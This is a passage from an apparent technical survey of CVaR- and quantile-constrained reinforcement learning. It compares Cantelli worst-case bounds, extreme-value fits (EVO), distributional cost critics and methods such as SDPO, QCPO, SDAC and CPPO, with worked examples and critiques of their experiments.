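This constraint has the same form as TRC's, with a larger multiplier on σ. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) gives the left-hand side as both the largest VaR and the largest CVaR possible for a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The upper bound on CVaR follows from splitting the episodes into the worst fraction ε, whose mean cost is the CVaR, and the rest. If the CVaR is μ + a, the rest must have mean μ − aε/(1 − ε), because the overall mean is μ. The difference between the two group means contributes a²ε/(1 − ε) to the variance. This contribution cannot exceed the total variance σ², so a ≤ σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

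Equality requires that costs do not vary within either group, so C takes only two values. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives this worst-case distribution explicitly. The high value is μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε), with probability ε, and the low value is μ − σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). VaR can come arbitrarily close to μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) if the high value's probability is slightly more than ε.

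So the constraint, which Tangri and Calliess designed for VaR, also limits CVaR at the same ε, and a policy that truly satisfies it meets both limits. In the earlier example, where one episode in fifty costs 100, the worst-case value at ε = 0.02 is 2 + 7 × 14 = 100. This equals the true CVaR, which the Gaussian formula put at 36.

### Where the conservatism comes from

The price is a multiplier that grows much faster than the Gaussian one as ε shrinks:

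| Tail fraction ε | Gaussian CVaR multiplier | Worst-case multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 31.6 |

With a mean cost of 100, a limit of 150 and ε = 0.02, the Gaussian constraint allows a standard deviation of up to 20.7, while Canary allows up to 7.1. If the costs are Gaussian, Canary loses reward by guarding against a heavier tail than they have.

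Most cost distributions differ noticeably from the two-value worst case. For the battery-limited robot in the previous section, the limit was about 6 standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality allows a violation probability of up to 2.7 per cent at that distance, but the measured probability was about 0.2 per cent.

The worst-case formula is conservative partly because it allows for distributions that cannot occur. At ε = 0.05, it gives 63 for the one-in-fifty example, whose true CVaR is 40. A distribution with this mean and a CVaR of 63 would need some negative costs. When costs are never negative, CVaR cannot exceed μ/ε, because the worst episodes cannot contribute more than the entire mean. Here that bound is 2/0.05 = 40, which equals the true CVaR. Cantelli's inequality gives a looser bound because it does not use the fact that costs are nonnegative.

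Unusually low costs also inflate this estimate, and by more than they inflate the Gaussian one. The earlier policy, which incurs a cost of 20 in 90 per cent of episodes and none in the rest, has a worst-case CVaR of 44 at ε = 0.05, compared with a Gaussian estimate of about 30, so Canary would reject it under a limit of 25.

In return, Canary can learn caution before any failure has occurred, because mean and variance respond to ordinary episodes, whereas a count of violations stays at zero until the first one. The February 2026 version of the paper tested this on EcoAnt, the task with the battery-limited robot. The robot starts out safe with a battery of 500 units and an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent. Tangri and Calliess found that, over five random seeds, Canary was the only method that never ran the battery flat during training. CPO, which received a cost of 1 for each failure, and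 a CVaR-constrained PPO both had failures.

Their other task, IcyLake, does little to test whether the constraint is too strict, because the most cautious route is the only acceptable one. The agent crosses a four-by-four grid of snow and ice with a cost limit of 15 at ε = 0.05. Snow always costs 2. Ice costs 0.5, plus another 10 with probability 0.1, so its average cost is lower. But any shortest route that includes ice exceeds the limit more than 5 per cent of the time. Only their method settled entirely on the snow route.

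### The cost so far as part of the state

To use the constraint, Canary must predict how an update changes the mean of C². TRC's version of this prediction leaves out the product of each new cost with the costs already incurred. Canary fixes the omission by adding two numbers to the state: y_t, the discounted cost so far in the episode, and the current discount γᵗ. Then

C² = Σ γᵗ(γᵗc_t² + 2y_tc_t)

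Squaring a sum of costs produces the product of each pair of different costs twice. The term 2y_tc_t adds both copies when the later cost occurs, since y_t already includes the earlier one.

In the two-step episode from the previous section, the first step costs 10 and the second costs 0 or 2. A second cost of 2 adds 2² + 2 × 10 × 2 = 44 to the squared total cost, which matches 12² − 10². Making the costlier action 1 percentage point more likely therefore raises the second moment by 0.44, compared with the 0.04 given by TRC's surrogate.

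The second moment is now an ordinary expected return, so a standard critic can learn it. Canary trains one critic for reward, one for cost and one for the squared-cost terms. Because the policy also receives the enlarged state, it can act more carefully late in an episode that has already accumulated a high cost.

Writing M for the mean of C² and substituting σ² = M − μ², the constraint becomes

(1/ε − 1)M + 2dμ − μ²/ε − d² ≤ 0

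CPO's surrogate works for M and μ but not for μ², because the square of an average cannot be written as the average of a sum of per-step costs, even with the enlarged state. Canary instead squares the surrogate for μ.

### The three-tier update

Canary replaces both limits with linear approximations and first works out how far one step inside the trust region could lower each of them. What it does next depends on the answer:

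- If one step can satisfy both limits, Canary maximizes reward subject to both.
- If it can satisfy the mean limit but not the Cantelli limit, Canary ignores reward and lowers the Cantelli expression as far as it can while keeping the mean within d.
- If it cannot satisfy even the mean limit, Canary takes CPO's recovery step on the mean.

The calculation takes little compute because three approximate solves involving H reduce the problem to a handful of numbers. Canary then checks the cases where neither, one or both limits bind, and keeps the best feasible answer. The first version of the algorithm enforced one constraint at a time, switching to plain CPO on the mean whenever the mean reached d.

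Giving the mean priority does not hurt a CVaR user, since CVaR is never below the mean. It can hurt a VaR user, because a few enormous costs can lift the mean above d while violations stay rare, but only if the mean exceeds d by a small fraction of the standard deviation σ. Tangri and Calliess apply Cantelli's inequality to the lower tail to show that if the mean exceeds d by more than σ/√(1/ε − 1), the violation probability must exceed ε. At ε = 0.02, that margin is σ/7.

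They also bound how far a first-tier update can overshoot the Cantelli limit. Let m₁ and m₂ be the largest expected advantages, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state for cost and for the squared-cost terms. The left-hand side of the expanded constraint is then at most

K[(1/ε − 1)m₂ + 2dm₁ + (2m₁/ε)(μ + m₁/(1 − γ))], where K = √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)²

Every term in the bound contains m₁ or m₂, and both shrink to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. Halving the step therefore cuts the bound to about a quarter, as in CPO, while TRC's bound only halves. The enlarged state thus improves the bound as well as the gradient.

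The proof of the bound, however, assumes that the means and advantages are known exactly, although estimating them from a small batch is the central difficulty. It also ignores the error from the linear approximations. The bound covers the Cantelli limit only in the first tier. In the second tier the theory bounds only the mean, and in the third only how much the mean can rise in one step. The overshoot is in units of squared cost, which does not translate directly into a violation probability.

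A more basic problem is that the bound is infinite in Tangri and Calliess's main experiments, because K divides by (1 − γ)² and they used a cost discount of γ = 1. Any evidence that Canary stays within its limit therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Fitting a curve to the excesses

Extreme value theory avoids the worst case by estimating the shape of the tail. Its central result here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Choose a threshold h and look only at costs above it. For a wide class of distributions, as h rises, the excesses C − h approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

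P(C − h > x, given C > h) ≈ (1 + ξx/τ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale τ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. The tail is heavy when ξ is positive, exponential in the limit at ξ = 0, and bounded above when ξ is negative. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean excess is infinite and CVaR does not exist.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this result to estimate CVaR from moderately bad episodes. They fit ξ and τ to the observed excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, and extrapolate. If a fraction p of episodes exceeds h, and ε is smaller than p, the fitted curve gives

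VaR = h + (τ/ξ)((p/ε)^ξ − 1)

CVaR = h + (τ/(1 − ξ))(1 + ((p/ε)^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Suppose 20 per cent of episodes cost more than 20, and the excesses have scale τ = 10 and shape ξ = 0.2. At ε = 0.02 the VaR is 49 and the CVaR is 69. If ξ is 0.4, the VaR rises to 58 and the CVaR to 100. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of roughly (1 + ξ)/√N for N excesses, which is 0.27 for ξ = 0.2 and N = 20, so 20 excesses are too few to distinguish these two tails reliably.

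The choice of threshold h is also a compromise, because a low h gives plenty of excesses that may not follow the Pareto curve, while a high h leaves too few to fit. Davar and colleagues reselect h during training with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, and use the sample average if no threshold passes.

### EVO's fitted constant

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, which builds the Pareto fit into CPO. EVO constrains a quantile of the cost return, so it is a VaR-type method and does not constrain CVaR. It fits the excesses over the mean cost, which is a low threshold by the standards of extreme value theory. It then estimates the cost quantile as the mean plus z, where z is a quantile of the fitted excesses.

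At each update, EVO requires

J_C(π_k) + (expected cost advantage of the new policy)/(1 − γ) + z ≤ d

The first two terms are CPO's surrogate for mean cost. The third term, z, comes from costs already observed and does not depend on the new policy, so its gradient is zero. One EVO update is therefore a CPO update with the limit lowered from d to d − z.

The EVO constraint does not distinguish between two policy changes that have the same effect on mean cost, even if one produces rare disasters and the other produces frequent small costs. If the update makes the change that produces disasters, z can rise when later data arrive, and EVO then requires a lower mean cost. Unlike EVO, TRC and Canary can directly favour the safer change through the gradient of the variance, even if their estimates of the tail are rough.

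(The paper's appendix writes the current excess as J_C − d, without z. This is presumably a slip, since the fitted tail would otherwise have no effect on the step.)

Davar and colleagues use the fitted tail to estimate the gradient. Their algorithm, which minimizes CVaR rather than constraining it, changes one policy parameter at a time by a small amount, simulates a new batch of episodes and refits the Pareto curve. The change in fitted CVaR gives the slope for that parameter. Because every parameter needs its own batch, the method is impractical for a network with thousands of them.

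EVO does not hold a fixed quantile either. Let ν be the share of all episodes that lies between the mean and the target quantile. If 40 per cent of episodes cost more than the mean, ν = 0.38 puts the target at the 98th percentile. Gao and colleagues adjust ν during training:

ν ← max(0, ν + β(J_C − d))

where β is a learning rate. The target moves further into the tail when mean cost is above d and back towards the mean when it is below. But the constraint itself keeps the mean below d whenever z is positive. Once it succeeds, ν falls until z reaches zero, and what remains is CPO's ordinary limit on the mean. How long the tail term survives depends on β. A user who wants 98 per cent of episodes under the limit has no setting that asks for it.

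### Reusing old costs

Because excesses are scarce, EVO also fits the curve to data from earlier policies. It multiplies each stored cost by the ratio of the stored action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

Ordinary importance sampling applies that ratio to an observation's weight and leaves its value unchanged. If an old episode cost 100 and the current policy is half as likely to produce it, it should count as half an episode costing 100, but EVO counts it as one episode costing 50. For a one-step task, the two treatments give the same mean but different tails, and EVO fits the tail. For a longer episode, the correct ratio is also a product over all its steps rather than the ratio for a single action.

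Gao and colleagues report that removing the old data made the fit more variable, as one would expect from a smaller sample. That result does not show whether the altered costs give the correct tail.

They also prove that the fitted quantile has lower variance than one estimated by quantile regression. The proof assumes both methods use the same number of samples, but the fit can use only costs above the mean. With 40 per cent of costs above the mean and a target at the 98th percentile, their formulas imply a 61 per cent reduction in variance, which falls to 3 per cent when the sample count is corrected.

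### EVO's experiments

Gao and colleagues compared EVO with CPO, WCSAC, Sauté and Simmer. The last two add the remaining safety budget to the state. They used four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and each method trained for ten million steps with six random seeds.

Their summary score divides the average return during training by the share of training episodes that broke the limit, plus a small constant. They then rescale it so that the five methods' scores on each task add up to about 1:

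| Task | EVO | CPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.192 (Sauté) |
| Car, goal | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.212 (Simmer) |
| Point robot, circle | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.211 (WCSAC) |
| Car, circle | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.229 (Sauté) |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.245 (Sauté) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.233 | 0.166 | 0.231 (Sauté) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.214 (Simmer) |
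| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.214 (Sauté) |

EVO beat CPO on all eight tasks and had the best score on seven. It led the runner-up by 43 and 26 per cent on the two goal tasks, by 12 per cent on the point robot's circle task, and by less than 4 per cent on the other four tasks it won.

The method needed little data or computing time. On the point robot's circle task, it stayed within the limit with as few as 10 samples for the fit, and on the goal task it did so reliably with more than 20. Training on the circle task took 11 hours 52 minutes with 20 samples, against 11 hours 23 minutes for CPO, and the Pareto fits took only 8 seconds of that. The fitted shape is so uncertain with 20 excesses that the lowered limit on the mean probably contributed more to this success than an accurate estimate of the tail did.

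In an ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted term with a constant quantile constraint, and the policies still met the limit but earned less reward. This suggests that adjusting the margin during training is useful. It does not show that the Pareto curve accounts for the higher reward, because the margin also changes with mean cost through ν.

Gao and colleagues describe EVO as achieving zero constraint violations, but the curves they base this on show average cost. Their zero-violation theorem likewise guarantees only that the next policy's mean cost stays within the limit d if the margin z is at least as large as CPO's error term. With their settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that term can reach 28 when the largest expected cost advantage is only 0.02, so the required margin would exceed the entire limit of 25.

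An average cost below the limit of 25 is weak evidence about the worst episodes. When Tetteh and Fleming tested CPO on the point robot's goal task with this limit, the final policies from three training runs had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Tetteh and Fleming did not test EVO, and Gao and colleagues do not report the CVaR of their trained policies, so it is unknown how EVO's worst episodes compare with the limit.

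## Critics that predict the whole cost distribution

A distributional cost critic predicts a set of quantiles of the future cost from each state, instead of only the mean. An algorithm can estimate the tail from these quantiles without assuming a normal distribution, a worst case or a Pareto distribution. But only a few of the quantiles lie in the tail, and those are the hardest to learn.

### Training the quantiles

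A typical critic has n outputs, q₁(s) to q_n(s), where q_i(s) estimates the quantile of future cost at level u_i = (2i − 1)/(2n). With 32 outputs, the levels run from 1/64 to 63/64 in steps of 1/32. Each output learns by quantile regression. For an observed or estimated future cost x, the loss at level u is

- u(x − q) if x is at or above the output q,
- (1 − u)(q − x) if x is below it.

At u = 0.95, the loss penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. The average loss is therefore smallest when 19 targets lie below q for every one above it, which makes q the 95th percentile.

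The targets could be the costs of complete episodes, but most critics bootstrap, meaning that they use their own predictions for the next state. After a step from s to s′ with cost c, the targets are c + γq₁(s′) to c + γq_n(s′). Training compares every output at s with every target, which gives n² errors of the form

c + γq_j(s′) − q_i(s)

A critic that predicts the whole cost distribution is trained with a distributional version of the temporal-difference error. On-policy training needs no correction for actions that an older policy chose, because the current policy generated every transition in the batch.

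The CVaR estimate is the mean of the top εn outputs. If εn is not a whole number, the last output gets a fractional weight, as the last episode does in a sample average.

### 1.6 outputs for a 5 per cent tail

With n = 32 outputs and ε = 0.05, εn is 1.6. The CVaR estimate is the highest output plus 0.6 times the second-highest, all divided by 1.6. These two outputs estimate the 98.4th and 95.3rd percentiles, and the other 30 are not used. At ε = 0.02, the estimate is just the highest output, and the critic has no output for costs above the 98.4th percentile.

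For a smooth distribution, this coarseness causes limited error. If costs are exponential with mean 1, the true CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 4.00, and 32 exact quantiles give 3.75, about 6 per cent too low. With 200 quantiles, the estimate is less than 1 per cent too low.

Rare disasters cause much larger errors. Suppose an episode costs 100 with some small probability and 0 otherwise, and the critic has learned all 32 quantiles perfectly:

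| Probability of disaster | True CVaR, ε = 0.05 | CVaR from 32 exact quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0 |
| 2% | 40 | 62.5 |
| 3% | 60 | 62.5 |
| 4% | 80 | 62.5 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |

The estimate jumps from 0 to 62.5 when the disaster probability passes 1/64, then stays there until it passes 3/64. Under a limit of 25, a policy at 1.5 per cent would appear perfectly safe, and one at 1.6 per cent far over the limit. Between jumps, making disasters rarer doesn't change the estimate, so the estimate provides no training signal for doing so.

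Adding quantile outputs makes the steps in the predicted distribution smaller but doesn't add data. With 200 outputs, the top one estimates the 0.9975 quantile, so only one target in 400 should lie above it. An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level u as an input, so it can predict any quantile, but it usually trains on levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If it draws 32 levels, on average 1.6 of them fall in the worst 5 per cent.

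The shortage of tail episodes is also a problem during training. For the output at level 63/64, each target above it pushes the output up 63 times as hard as each target below pushes it down. If a batch contains no bad episodes, nearly all the pushes are downward, and the output drifts down until the next bad episode pulls it back up. A low learning rate reduces this drift but also delays the critic's response when a policy becomes more dangerous.

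### How bootstrapping, smoothing and crossing distort the tail

Bootstrapping can erase a risk that builds up over many steps. Suppose each step of a ten-step episode has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 100 and ends the episode. At the last step, the chance of disaster is below 1/64, so all 32 exact quantiles are 0. At the step before, the critic's targets are 100 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise the next state's predictions, which are all 0, so its 32 outputs are all 0 again. The same happens at every earlier step. The critic predicts no risk at the start, although 9.6 per cent of episodes end in disaster and the true CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 100.

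Training on the costs of complete episodes gives the correct CVaR in this example, because about 9.6 per cent of the targets at the start are then 100, which is enough to raise the top three outputs to 100. This also adds noise, the same trade-off as in generalized advantage estimation.

Smoothing the quantile loss is a smaller change with less predictable effects. The loss has a kink at zero error, and many implementations replace the region around it with a quadratic curve, which gives the quantile Huber loss. If the quadratic region is wide compared with the spread of costs, the outputs are no longer quantiles. For a normal distribution, the output at level 63/64 is then too low, at about 1.57 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.15. If the cost is 100 with 1 per cent probability and 0 otherwise, the same output is too high, at 39 instead of 0. The width of the region is in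 units of cost, so rescaling the costs changes the tail estimate unless the width is rescaled too.

Crossing occurs because a plain quantile critic does not force its outputs into order, so the output for the 95th percentile can exceed the one for the 98th. Averaging the outputs assigned to the highest percentiles adds no bias of its own. Sorting all the outputs first and averaging the largest does add bias, because it tends to select outputs whose errors are positive. If two outputs have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the larger one is on average 0.56s too high. Sorting therefore makes the constraint somewhat stricter, and this effect is largest when the critic is least accurate.

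### SDPO: a barrier inside the PPO objective

Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined distributional critics with PPO in an algorithm called Safe Distributional Policy Optimization (SDPO). It extends an earlier interior-point method that limits expected costs. An interior-point method keeps the policy inside the permitted region by adding a term that falls without bound as the policy approaches the edge. For a CVaR limit, SDPO maximizes

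J_PPO(θ) + ln(d − CVaR)/G

where J_PPO is the clipped PPO objective and G is a constant that sets how sharply the barrier rises. The gradient is

∇J_PPO − ∇CVaR / (G(d − CVaR))

The factor 1/(G(d − CVaR)) acts as a Lagrange multiplier that SDPO recomputes at every update. With G = 20, the factor is 0.01 when the estimated CVaR is 5 below the limit and 0.1 when it is 0.5 below. Zhang and Weng prove that the barrier lowers the PPO objective by at most 1/G per constraint, provided the optimizer finds the exact solution and that solution satisfies certain regularity conditions.

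The method must start from a safe policy, such as one that keeps a robot still or a portfolio in cash, and the CVaR estimate must stay below the limit d. Above d, the logarithm is undefined and the gradient formula changes sign, so following it would increase the CVaR. A coarse critic makes crossing the limit more likely, since its estimate can jump past d after a small change in the policy.

The CVaR gradient is another problem because the policy-gradient theorem covers expected sums, and CVaR is not one. SDPO connects the policy network to the cost critic and differentiates through both. The resulting gradient, which Zhang and Weng call exact, is exact only for the critic's prediction. Because the critic was trained on the old policy's costs, its slope can be wrong even where its prediction is right.

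SDPO's critic is an implicit quantile network, so the algorithm can sample all its quantile levels from the tail when it computes CVaR. It calculates a CVaR for each starting state and averages them. Zhang and Weng present this as the cautious choice, but the average cannot exceed the CVaR of whole episodes with random starting states and may be well below it.

The experiments with a CVaR limit applied it to the lower tail of reward, which had to stay above a floor. The first test used randomly generated decision problems with 1,000 states and 10 actions. SDPO and an earlier Lagrangian method both brought the mean of the worst tenth of returns to the required level of 51, but SDPO got there faster. The second test used stock prices from 2019, with tail fractions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and a floor of zero to rule out losses. All three SDPO agents eventually earned more than unconstrained PPO,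 which broke the constraint, and the agent with a tail fraction of 0.1 earned the most.

In Zhang and Weng's Safety Gym experiments, which limited expected cost, SDPO achieved higher reward than its non-distributional predecessor, learned faster, or both. These results are good evidence that distributional critics help PPO learn, but they do not test the tail estimate, because an expected-cost limit weights all the quantiles equally.

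### CVaR-CPO: quantiles of the excess

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present CVaR-CPO, an algorithm that extends the state so that the CVaR constraint becomes a limit on an ordinary expected cost. They bound how far the CVaR-related performance of two policies can differ, use the bound to justify a trust region, and solve for the update with a Lagrangian.

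As in the actor-critic algorithms of Chow and colleagues, the extended state includes the cost so far, so the expected excess over the threshold η is well defined in every state. One can easily estimate it from a distributional critic's predicted quantiles by adding the cost so far to each, subtracting η, replacing negative results with zero and taking the average.

Suppose η = 20, there is no discounting, and a critic with four outputs predicts future costs of 0, 4, 10 and 30 from some state. If the episode has already cost 12, the excesses over η are 0, 0, 2 and 22, with a mean of 6. If it has cost nothing so far, the excesses from the same state are 0, 0, 0 and 10, with a mean of 2.5.

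This use of the critic draws on more outputs in dangerous states, where many predictions exceed the remaining budget. It doesn't help at the start of an episode, because when η equals the VaR, only the top fraction ε of outputs exceeds η, so a critic with 32 outputs still relies on one or two of them.

Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-CPO satisfied its constraints on simulated control tasks and performed about as well as most other safe reinforcement learning methods. Tangri and Calliess say that the quantile estimates in CVaR-CPO and some other methods complicate the architecture and produce fragile constraint gradients, because the gradients come only from the worst fraction of episodes. This objection is strongest for a new critic, since a trained one has also learned from earlier batches. However, a trained critic's highest outputs can rise only when some target exceeds them.

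### QCPO: a gradient for the quantile itself

Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO) limits VaR instead of CVaR. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice depends on the user, because an insurer setting premiums needs to know the size of the losses, while a maker of self-driving cars needs to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident. QCPO addresses two problems that CVaR methods also face: a tail quantity with no ordinary policy gradient and a critic with few outputs in the tail.

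Mean future cost satisfies a simple recursion, in which the mean at s is the average of c plus γ times the mean at s′. Quantiles don't. Jung and colleagues show that a quantile q(s) approximately satisfies a weighted version:

q(s) ≈ E[ μ · (c + γq(s′)) ]

The weight μ averages to 1 and is large for transitions that are likely to lead to a total cost of exactly q(s). For example, suppose q(s) is 15, the step has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. The remaining cost must then be 14 for the total to equal q(s), and the weight is the probability density of a remaining cost of 14 from s′, divided by the density of a total cost of 15 from s. A next state gets almost no weight if a remaining cost of 14 is nearly impossible from there, whether its costs are far lower or far higher.

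The weighted formula allows QCPO to rewrite the quantile as an ordinary expected sum by adding an extra cost to each step:

extra cost = (μ − 1)(c + γq(s′))

QCPO computes the extra cost under the old policy and holds it fixed during the update. It then forms a quantile advantage, c + (extra cost) + γq(s′) − q(s). PPO uses the reward advantage minus λ times the quantile advantage.

The weights require probability densities, which a list of quantiles does not supply. QCPO therefore fits a Weibull curve to the critic's four highest outputs:

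P(future cost > x) = exp(−(x/B)^p)

Two further networks predict the scale B and the shape p for each state. The motivation is large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probability of extreme totals decays. The true decay rate is hard to derive, so Jung and colleagues approximate it by a power of x and learn the exponent p. A Gaussian tail fixes p at 2. The value of p affects extrapolation. If the 90th percentile is 10, the 99th is 20 when p = 1 but only 14 when p = 2. Four critic outputs are few for estimating two parameters, but a plain CVaR average uses only 1.6.

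The theory assumes that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the cost distribution is smooth. Neither holds in most of the experiments. Three of the four test environments choose the next goal at random, and the cost is 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle and 0 otherwise, so every contact-free episode has a total cost of exactly 0.

QCPO nevertheless worked well in those environments, which are navigation tasks based on Safety Gym. With a cost limit of 15, PPO with an expected-cost constraint kept the mean near 15 but exceeded the limit in roughly 30 to 35 per cent of episodes. QCPO kept the violation probability close to its targets of 10 and 20 per cent, over ten random seeds. Jung and colleagues also tried targets of 5 and 2 per cent in two of the environments, and QCPO met both but took longer to do so. They measured the violation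 probability over the latest 100 episodes, so at the 2 per cent target each measurement of a run is based on about two violations.

WCSAC, the off-policy algorithm with a Gaussian critic, exceeded its target violation probability on one of these tasks. Jung and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Weibull tail and retrained the algorithm, which then met targets of 10 and 20 per cent. The Weibull tail therefore helps even without QCPO's gradient, at least in an off-policy algorithm on one task.

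### SDAC: a distributional critic with a mean-plus-deviation constraint

The safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), from Kim and colleagues, has a critic with 25 quantile outputs. Its policy update uses the mean of these outputs and the mean of their squares to compute TRC's formula, the mean plus k(ε) standard deviations, rather than averaging the highest outputs. SDAC therefore constrains the same Gaussian estimate of CVaR as TRC, and even an accurate critic doesn't remove the formula's errors.

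Using one critic for both moments prevents the predicted variance in a state from being negative, which can happen in TRC. The estimate also uses all 25 outputs, so noise in any one of them affects it less.

However, a critic with only 25 quantile outputs can miss rare disasters. The top output is at level 0.98, so with exact quantile regression, a disaster with a probability below 2 per cent can be missing from all 25. The mean and standard deviation computed from them then omit it too, whereas an ordinary critic trained on squared error would still include it in the mean. The error is modest for smoother tails. With exponential costs, for example, 25 exact quantiles understate the standard deviation by about 6 per cent.

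Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They decided against a true CVaR constraint with a threshold variable because earlier experiments by Kim and Oh suggested that the extra variable could destabilize training.

SDAC's main contribution to distributional critics is its training target, which applies the idea behind generalized advantage estimation to whole distributions. The target mixes predictions made after one step of observed cost, two steps, three steps and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor κ each time. (The paper calls this factor λ.) SDAC builds the mixture backwards from the end of the stored trajectory:

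1. Take the target distribution for the next step, multiply it by γ and add the current cost.
2. Mix it with the one-step target, which uses the critic's prediction for the next state.
3. Sort the resulting values and reduce them to 50 quantiles, so that memory use does not grow with the length of the episode.

SDAC is off-policy because it learns from a replay buffer of the last 100,000 steps. It therefore also weights the longer targets by how likely the current policy is to take the stored actions, which an on-policy version would not need to do. Kim and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the exact target converges to the true distribution if the critic has infinitely many outputs.

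They measured the effect of κ on a toy problem with two states and bell-shaped rewards. The table gives the distance between the learned and true return distributions, with its standard deviation over five successive measurements in brackets:

| κ | After 5 iterations | After 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step targets) | 4.81 (0.17) | 2.84 (0.07) |
| 0.5 | 4.62 (0.19) | 2.06 (0.07) |
| 0.9 | 4.14 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.02) |
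| 1 (observed returns) | 2.89 (0.77) | 1.11 (0.48) |

After 25 iterations, one-step targets still had three times the error of targets with κ = 0.9. Using only observed returns reduced the error fastest at first, but the error never stabilized. In a Safety Gym task, raising κ likewise led to fewer constraint violations but lowered the reward. SDAC's default is κ = 0.97.

With ε = 0.25, SDAC met its limit on average cost in all four Safety Gym tasks, and the next-best method had 1.78 times as many violations during training. In the paper's other main result, SDAC satisfied several constraints at once in about half as many steps as the next-best method. Those experiments used walking robots with ε = 1, which removes the standard deviation from the constraint, so they limited only expected costs.

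SDAC's distributional critic appears to have mainly improved reward, and it is less clear that it made the algorithm safer. Kim and colleagues attribute SDAC's advantage over off-policy TRC to this critic, but SDAC also estimates the effect of an update from predictions for state-action pairs, whereas off-policy TRC reweights stored actions. In their ablation on one navigation task, the distributional critic alone gave a reward similar to the full algorithm's but left the cost above the limit. The state-action predictions alone brought the cost down quickly but gave the lowest reward.

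### Predicted tails against observed costs

The direct way to check a critic is to run the policy for many complete episodes and compare their costs with the critic's predictions. If the critic has 32 outputs and the top one is correct, one episode in 64 should exceed it, or about 16 in 1,000, give or take 4. A count of 31 would show that the output was near the 97th percentile, but a count of 20 would be unremarkable. Even 1,000 episodes therefore give only a rough check on the top output, which matters most.

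The on-policy evidence is mostly less direct than this. QCPO's violation rates are close to target, as expected if its quantiles are accurate. But Jung and colleagues adjust the multiplier to control the violation probability, and this feedback can compensate for a biased quantile. Kim and colleagues compare a learned distribution with the true one in a toy experiment. However, they measure the error over the entire distribution of a well-behaved reward, and a critic can do well on that measure but still estimate the tail poorly.

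*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) bounds the error in CVaR when it is computed from predicted quantiles. If e is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles over all levels, the error in CVaR is at most e/√ε. At ε = 0.05, this is about 4.5 times e, so if the quantiles are typically off by 2, CVaR could be off by about 9. The worst case occurs when all the error lies in the tail, which is plausible because the top outputs learn from so few targets. The bound is a mathematical result that also holds for on-policy critics, but it doesn't give the size of e in practice.

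The more recent evidence on how trained critics behave comes from off-policy algorithms, whose critics may make different errors than those in on-policy methods such as PPO. Keswani and colleagues found that a noisy optimizer helped their reward critics but destabilized the cost critic, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and constraint violations. They also updated the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate, so that an early underestimate of risk would not keep the penalty too low. Their main results on ten tasks give mean costs, so they don't show how accurate the critic's final tail predictions were.

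Critics may also overestimate risk. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained WCSAC with quantile critics in a small maze. A short path to the goal had a low average cost but a slight chance of a very high one, while a long path had a fixed cost within the limit. When the chance of the high cost was small enough, the agent took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the critic overestimated the cost of the long path and so discouraged the agent from exploring it.

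To fix this, they train several cost critics and, during exploration, lower each predicted quantile in proportion to how much the critics disagree. The agent then found the long path. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that the critics lack data, but it cannot reveal errors they all share. For example, if each critic has 32 outputs and a disaster occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, they can all predict a CVaR of zero.

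## An auxiliary threshold variable inside PPO updates

The threshold variable η is a single number that carries information about the tail from one batch to the next, whereas a distributional critic uses a whole network to do this. The algorithm adjusts η after each batch until it settles near the VaR. CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO), from Ying and colleagues, adds η to PPO and penalizes episodes whose outcomes are worse than η.

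### CPPO's Lagrangian

CPPO constrains the lower tail of the reward and has no separate cost. The mean return over the worst fraction ε of episodes must be at least some floor f. Later papers that use CPPO to limit a cost have adapted it.

Let R be the total discounted reward of an episode. With the signs reversed, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the Lagrangian

L(θ, η, λ) = −J(θ) + λ( E[(η − R)⁺]/ε − η + f )

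CPPO lowers L in θ and η and raises it in λ, using these gradients:

- for η: λ( P(R ≤ η)/ε − 1 )
- for θ: −E[ ∇log P(episode) × ( R − λ(η − R)⁺/ε ) ]
- for λ: E[(η − R)⁺]/ε − η + f

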